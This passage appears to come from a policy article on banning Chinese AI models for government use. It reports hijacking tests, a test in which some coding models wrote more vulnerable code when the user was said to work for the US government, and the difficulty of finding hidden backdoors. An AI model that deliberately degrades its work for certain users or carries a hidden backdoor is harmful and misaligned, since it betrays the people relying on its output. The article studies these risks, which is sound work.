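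Open weights don't explain the weakness, because gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same tests. DeepSeek has released several models since then, so the 12-fold figure may no longer hold.

In June 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and found that three wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of one of the three, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130 percent. This looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove sabotage, because models can pick up odd associations from their training text. Testing American models with the same prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. Whatever the cause, an agency would be unwise to use Qwen3-Coder for its own software.

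These findings justify avoiding the models that did badly, but a ban on all Chinese models also covers those that might pass every test. The best argument for the wider ban is that testers can't reliably find a hidden backdoor, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. An agency that guards secrets can reasonably refuse that risk even without proof that a backdoor exists.

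The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case for research and some national security work. Last July, Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse an attack without refusing. A Pentagon team in the same position might have had to request a waiver before it could use GLM-5.2. Such a team could now try Beam, which performs about as well as GLM-5.2 according to Reflection's own figures.
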